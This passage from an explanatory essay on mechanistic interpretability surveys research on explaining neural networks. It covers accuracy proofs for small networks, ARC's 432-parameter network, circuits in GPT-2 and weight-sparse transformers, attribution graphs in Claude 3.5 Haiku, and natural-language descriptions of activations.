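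The proof then calculates how far the real network could differ from the idealised one. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points in the idealised network. If the differences could reduce the lead by at most 2 points, the real network must also be right. If they could reduce it by 4, the proof counts the input as a mistake.

Using the new account, Wu and colleagues proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. For about half the networks, they proved nothing. When they inspected those networks, they found that many departed from the account. Some, for example, had no hidden units for certain pairs of arrows. Earlier checks had missed these departures because all 100 networks had the properties that the two older accounts described.

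Earlier researchers had tested the coset account with interventions. Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the interventions on a network for which the account can't be true, so such results don't show that the account is true. But a guarantee of 0% doesn't show that an account is false either. Wu and colleagues proved that a hidden unit's response to one of the inputs fits their arrow account exactly when it has both of the older properties, so each rival account had correctly described part of the mechanism.

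### Small errors that add up

A true explanation can still lead to a useless guarantee because small errors add up. Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If they are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is usually below 0.1, but a worst-case proof has to allow for a total of 1.

Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified each of the matrices that determine attention. The error in each matrix was small, but the worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. Yip and colleagues had the same problem with their rectangles. The actual errors were 3% to 5%, but without running every input they could prove only upper bounds of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency.

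Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why random errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, some true explanations have no short proofs. People could still understand these explanations and test them on random inputs, but they couldn't use them to guarantee that a network will never do something dangerous.

Researchers have also had to write these proofs by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but describes several layers at once. In a test on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds within a single layer but none for the whole model.

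Some of the error arises because several crosscoder features influence the same hidden unit, and the proof treats all but the strongest as noise. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total influence on a unit. Training the crosscoder to avoid these overlaps raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in the crosscoder's error, and to 80% with a 20% increase. The error in the proof therefore comes partly from how researchers describe the network, and a better description can reduce it.

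Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that the outputs of certain circuits in image-recognition networks stay close to the full network's output for every image in a region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a particular photograph. Software for verifying neural networks can check this by treating the network and the circuit as one large network and calculating how far apart their outputs can get. Circuits that other researchers' methods found by testing a sample of images often stopped matching the network after tiny changes to an image. Like circuit scores, these proofs don't show what the components do.

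### A network with 432 parameters

Networks much smaller than the one that adds modulo 113 can be harder to explain. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC studied three closely related networks in detail. Each reads a list of numbers one at a time and outputs the position of the second largest.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
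|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Five of 16 hidden units explained |

ARC treats an explanation as an estimate of a network's accuracy deduced from its weights rather than measured on examples. The smallest network has to identify the second-largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. It compares a multiple of the first number with a multiple of the second, and the multipliers depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the multipliers are equal to within about one part in 2,000, so the network can go wrong only if the two numbers are almost the same. This implies an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured.

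ARC considers an explanation complete if the coincidences it depends on total no more bits than the selection that training applied to the weights. A yes-or-no fact that could have gone either way counts as one bit. The explanation of the smallest network needs 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons between multipliers, and 22 for the two near-equalities. It is plausible that training applied at least 40 bits of selection to this network.

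The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden units. Of the units ARC explained, one stores roughly the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how far the latest number exceeds that earlier maximum. After the network reads 0.3, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9, the first unit would hold about 0.7 and the second about 0.2. Three more units store similar quantities, such as how far the latest number falls short of the largest when one earlier position is left out. ARC used this idea to build a 99% accurate network by hand, but it has 22 hidden units instead of 16. The handmade network shows one way to do the task, but ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's units to units in it.

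Most of the other 11 units have dense connections, so there is no obvious way to study them separately. The descriptions of the first five are also approximate, and the errors matter more as the analysis moves on to more complicated units. ARC therefore can't use its partial explanation to estimate the network's accuracy as efficiently as it can by running the network on random examples. It has published this as an open challenge.

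The network has a short description, so this failure must have another cause. Its 432 weights, at 32 bits each, take up less than two kilobytes and would fit on one printed page. Like the rule for a cellular automaton, that page would describe the mechanism completely without making it easy to understand. Size is a poor guide to whether people can explain a network, since they have explained the one that adds modulo 113, which has about 500 times as many weights.

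However, the two cases use different standards. Nanda and colleagues didn't deduce their network's accuracy from its weights, whereas ARC wants to account for every mistake a 95%-accurate network makes. Someone could know roughly how the 432-parameter network finds the second-largest number and still be unable to predict how often it fails. ARC is also looking for automated methods, whether or not people can follow the results, and says "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach.

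### How the tasks were chosen

Researchers chose addition, permutations and finding the largest number because these tasks have short, exact descriptions. Premise 3 was therefore false of the networks' behaviour from the start, and the results can't show whether it is true of models that write essays or computer programs.

However, researchers didn't choose the mechanisms these networks learned. They knew that the network would learn to add, but not that it would use cosines, and training could have produced a patchwork like the cellular automata that Wolfram trained. The networks are therefore a fairer test of premise 4 than of premise 3. They show that training sometimes produces a method people can understand, but not how often. Results are mixed even on simple tasks, as with ARC's network and the permutation networks, of which Wu and colleagues could explain only half.

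The simplicity of the tasks also made the mechanisms easier to recognise. Mathematicians have long used sines and cosines to study modular arithmetic, so Nanda and colleagues knew what the waves in the weights might be for. They could also check their account on all 12,769 inputs. Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work, and they expect larger models to use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks. In a language model, researchers rarely have a formula for what a component should compute, and they can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

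## Circuits for single behaviours in language models

Nobody has explained a whole language model as thoroughly as the network that adds modulo 113. Researchers usually pick one behaviour, such as closing a quotation mark, and look for the parts of the model that produce it. Explaining one behaviour both faithfully and comprehensibly would refute the broadest form of the dilemma, that no explanation of anything in a capable model can be both, but it would not show that people can explain the rest of the model.

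### Choosing between two names

The best-known example is indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues studied it in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. They sorted the 26 heads in their circuit into seven classes, five of which produce the answer together:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has appeared before. Previous token heads and induction heads detect the same thing by a longer route, which uses the word after the first "John".
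2. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes other heads attend less to "John". The S stands for "subject".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it into the output.

The other two classes are heads that lower the logit of the right name and backup heads that take over when the usual heads are missing. In short, the model finds the name that occurs twice and gives the other one. A reader can follow this summary and use it to predict the model's answer for other names.

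Wang and colleagues found that the circuit preserved 87% of the model's preference for the right name, but other ways of measuring this give very different figures. They acknowledged gaps in their understanding. The circuit contains only attention heads, so it doesn't explain what the layers of hidden units contribute. The short rule is also more reliable than the model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found that GPT-2 small gave the expected name on only 79.7% of prompts, so a full account would have to explain why the method fails on the others.

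A component's role can also depend on where in the sentence it acts. The duplicate token heads matter at the second "John", for example, and the name movers at the last word. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out that automated methods had assumed that a circuit is the same at every position.

Other published circuits are incomplete too. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested whether six of them preserve the model's behaviour, contain all the parts responsible for it, and leave out unnecessary parts. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand came close to meeting all three criteria, while those they had discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

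### Training a model to have simpler circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried changing the model instead of the method of analysis. Most language models are dense, meaning nearly all their weights are nonzero and each unit exchanges information with many others. Units are also often polysemantic, responding to several seemingly unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units.

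Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two continuations of a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value.

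One task uses the rule that a Python string must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that it began with. The model applies this rule as follows:

1. An early layer processes the opening mark. One hidden unit becomes positive for either kind of mark, so it shows where the string begins. Another becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
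2. When it is time to close the string, an attention head finds the position where the first unit was active.
3. The head copies the type from that position. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value makes it write a single one.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a hidden unit or one of the channels through which parts of the model exchange information. The circuit is sufficient for the task, because the model still performs well when everything outside it is fixed at its average value. It is also necessary, because removing it from the intact model severely harms performance. Gao and colleagues caution that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

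Across all the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each.

| Task | Method | Connections between the main components and the rest of the model | How sure Gao and colleagues are |
|---|---|---|---|
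| Close a string | Find the opening mark and copy its type | 41 | Confident |
| Close a flat or nested list | Average a signal for opening brackets and compare it with a threshold | 283 | Reasonably confident |
| Remember whether a variable is a set or a string | Copy the variable's name to the place that gives its type, then use the name to find the type later | Not more than 100 | They believe it |

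The list circuit led to the prediction that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The model should close a nested list with two brackets instead of one. To tell the two kinds of list apart, it averages the bracket signal over all the preceding text instead of counting brackets. Suppose it treats a list as nested when the average is above 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, while a flat list with one has 0.1, so the model gets both right. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the model would be expected to close it with only one bracket.

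Gao and colleagues found that the full model does make this mistake on long lists, as do dense models of similar ability. They also made the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. This is better evidence than a high faithfulness score, because the explanation predicted unfamiliar errors on inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

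### Whether a more legible model avoids the dilemma

Sparse models are more legible than dense models of comparable ability, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run. Gao and colleagues have had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models, but they hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

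Someone who wants a sparse model's simpler circuits must accept less ability or use much more computing power to get the same ability. That may be reasonable for a small model that makes serious decisions, but not for a general assistant. However, the dilemma is about explanations, and needing more computing power doesn't make the explanation of the string circuit any less faithful. The trade-off between ability and legibility wasn't fixed either. When Gao and colleagues made a model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both improved.

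A sparse model's circuit doesn't necessarily explain a dense model. Gao and colleagues therefore trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They gave the models a string that began with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's activations to represent a single mark instead, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The same procedure had a smaller effect in another task, where it made the dense model more likely to end a line with a colon.

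These experiments suggest that the models have something in common, though both tasks are simple. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". This is premise 3 stated as a possibility, and nobody has ruled it out.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But one weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways, so an explanation of what it does on one kind of text may be incomplete.

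### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's interpretability team developed a method for models that nobody designed to be legible. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output:

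1. Train a replacement model, in which features take the place of the hidden units. As in a sparse autoencoder, only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas". The replacement for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for each token.
2. Run the original and the replacement on the chosen prompt. Wherever their activations differ, add an error term that makes up the difference. Take the attention patterns, which determine where each head looks, from the original.
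3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output.
4. Remove the features and connections with little influence, and group similar features by hand.
5. Test the resulting account by changing features in the original model.

For example, Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. One was a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. In the other, the model first works out that the state is Texas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

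Lindsey and colleagues checked this by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features made it name other state capitals, and suppressing the features for saying a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals. These results are strong evidence that Haiku uses the intermediate step. They also contradict the idea that any account short enough to follow must miss the real reasoning, although this account covers only one prompt.

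Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful examples reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They chose to publish cases that had worked. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method, so it doesn't depend on one laboratory's tools.

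The error terms make the replacement's output identical to the original's, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right. Without them, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as that model only 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues made this test fairly hard by leaving out prompts on which the original model was very confident.

They also measured how much a graph loses when it gets smaller. Their completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features in the graph instead of from error terms or deleted nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, the scores were:

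| Nodes in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

The graphs become less complete as they get smaller, but gradually. The smallest has about a ninth as many nodes as the largest and is two-thirds as complete. Ameisen and colleagues didn't calculate scores for their hand-drawn summaries, which often leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that indicate a prompt is about arithmetic.

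A complete graph could still be wrong about the mechanism, because the replacement model might reach the same answer as the original by different steps. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model, the effects on other features were fairly close to what the graphs implied, with a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same changes to both models, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Long chains of steps are therefore less trustworthy than short ones unless researchers test them directly.

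### Adding with many rules at once

Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku uses several methods at the same time to add 36 and 59. Some features respond to the last digits and compute that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Others respond to the approximate size of the numbers and estimate a total of around 92. Only one number within five of 92 ends in 5, so the two results together give 95.

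Suppressing the feature for the final 6 made the model answer 98. It kept the right tens digit but apparently added 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for the final 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but the answer was 91. The account is right about the separate routes but doesn't exactly predict every effect of disrupting one.

The model needs intermediate rules for pairs of digits because a feature can't recognise a total in one step. Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each number and becomes active when the result is above zero. Let p(1) and p(2) be the contributions of 1 and 2 as the first number, and q(3) and q(4) those of 3 and 4 as the second. To recognise a total of 5, the feature must be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so

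p(1) + q(4) > 0 and p(2) + q(3) > 0.

Adding the inequalities and rearranging gives

[p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)] > 0.

At least one of the brackets must then be positive, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Features for particular combinations of digits avoid this problem, and later features can combine their results.

Other researchers call this kind of arithmetic a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules that are each only partly informative. Ameisen and colleagues agree that the model has no single procedure like one a programmer would write. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent in two-digit addition. Some of the rules resemble the Clock method from modular addition, but others, such as features for totals that begin with 9, do not.

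This is some of the best evidence that a simple behaviour can have a complicated mechanism. "It adds the numbers" describes the behaviour well but leaves out how the model does it. A full list of the rules would be long, but a reader doesn't need all of them to follow one sum. The general method can also be stated in one sentence: the model estimates the total, looks up the last digit, and combines the two.

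The result may help explain why a search for the carried 1 in the language model Llama 3.1 found directions that the model hardly needed for addition. If Llama adds the way Haiku does, it may have no separate carrying step. An explanation based on parallel rules would then be true of the mechanism and nearly as easy to follow as the false one based on carrying.

### Translating activations into text

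Newer methods describe a model's activations in ordinary language. *LatentQA* trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, but this required examples with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for such examples by using two modified copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and describes it in a few paragraphs. The other tries to recreate the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a closer match.

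They measure the match by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation).

Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect match would score 1. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that researchers use this score because they don't know what the activation encodes, so they can't check directly whether a description is right.

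But a good match doesn't guarantee a true description. A text can score well even if it is unreadable or doesn't mean what it appears to mean, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries and penalised the system for straying too far from normal writing. The descriptions still contain false details. For example, a passage about a dynasty might lead to a description that mentions a king who isn't in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually get the theme right, and that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

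Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions capture something that influences the output. Lindsey and colleagues had found that, after a line ending in "grab it", Haiku activates features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" before it begins the next line. In Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model from 2026, the descriptions at the same point also mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The next line often ended in "mouse" or "house", but the intervention succeeded only about half the time.

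An incomplete description can still be useful. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

Text of this kind describes the model's state at one point in the calculation, not the steps before or after it. Researchers need interventions or a circuit to connect one state to the next. The J++ lens has the same limitation. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present it as a better way to read out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. In their tests, it found the intermediate results of the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions.

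### Whether individual neurons are legible

All these methods except weight-sparse training assume that a model's hidden units, or neurons, are too confusing to understand without some kind of translation. Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, suggest that about 90% of the neurons examined have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. By contrast, a project that Cammarata started in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

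Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and better-designed models, and argues that neurons with seemingly unrelated jobs usually acquired them in steps, with each idea leading to the next. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay's argument a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also finds that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active.

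If this is right, premise 4 is somewhat less appealing, because the parts of a large model would be understandable without any replacement. But someone could know what each neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of them produce an answer. ARC could describe five units of its 432-parameter network and still not explain the whole network.

### What the accounts leave out

In the December 2026 statement on his team's priorities, Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. The team changed focus partly because recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Investigators who want to know why a model misbehaved therefore need to know what was happening inside it at that moment, but don't need to explain everything else. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*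 explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a year earlier.

A partial account may omit noise, rules for rare cases, or part of the reasoning, and researchers have found experimental examples that fit each possibility. We can't tell which of these is missing just from knowing that a complete account is difficult.

Most of the sparse model is irrelevant to the string task. Fixing everything outside the circuit at its average value barely changes performance, so the omitted parts can't contribute much to the model's reasoning on those inputs. They may still matter for other kinds of code, and some of the circuit's nodes have other uses in that code.

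The error terms in attribution graphs are harder to dismiss, because removing them changes the 18-layer model's prediction half the time. They may contain features that the replacement failed to learn, or they may be small, meaningless errors that add up from layer to layer. Researchers can test this by adding random noise of the same size as the error terms to the original activations. If the noise does much less harm than removing the error terms, the error terms must contain information that the model uses.

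Average results can also hide rare cases. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that when Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations from a mixture-of-experts model, the loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that most weak activations contribute little on ordinary text. But testingthewaters points out that a major purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in unexpected situations. Measuring the loss separately for different kinds of prompt would show whether a few unusual kinds account for most of the rise.

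Some of what is omitted is part of the reasoning. Ameisen and colleagues describe how features for Copenhagen activate a feature for Denmark, and how the two then strengthen each other over several layers. Their replacement model merges such repeated steps, so its graph doesn't show this mutual strengthening. If the original model works this way, the graph is simpler than the mechanism and wrong about how the answer builds up.

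Attribution graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information a head moved but not why it attended to that position. This omission would be serious for the sentence about Mary and John, because the model chooses between the names largely by making the name mover heads attend to "Mary" instead of "John". A graph with fixed attention patterns could show that the heads copied "Mary", but not what kept them from attending to "John". Wang and colleagues' circuit includes that step, which can be described in one sentence.
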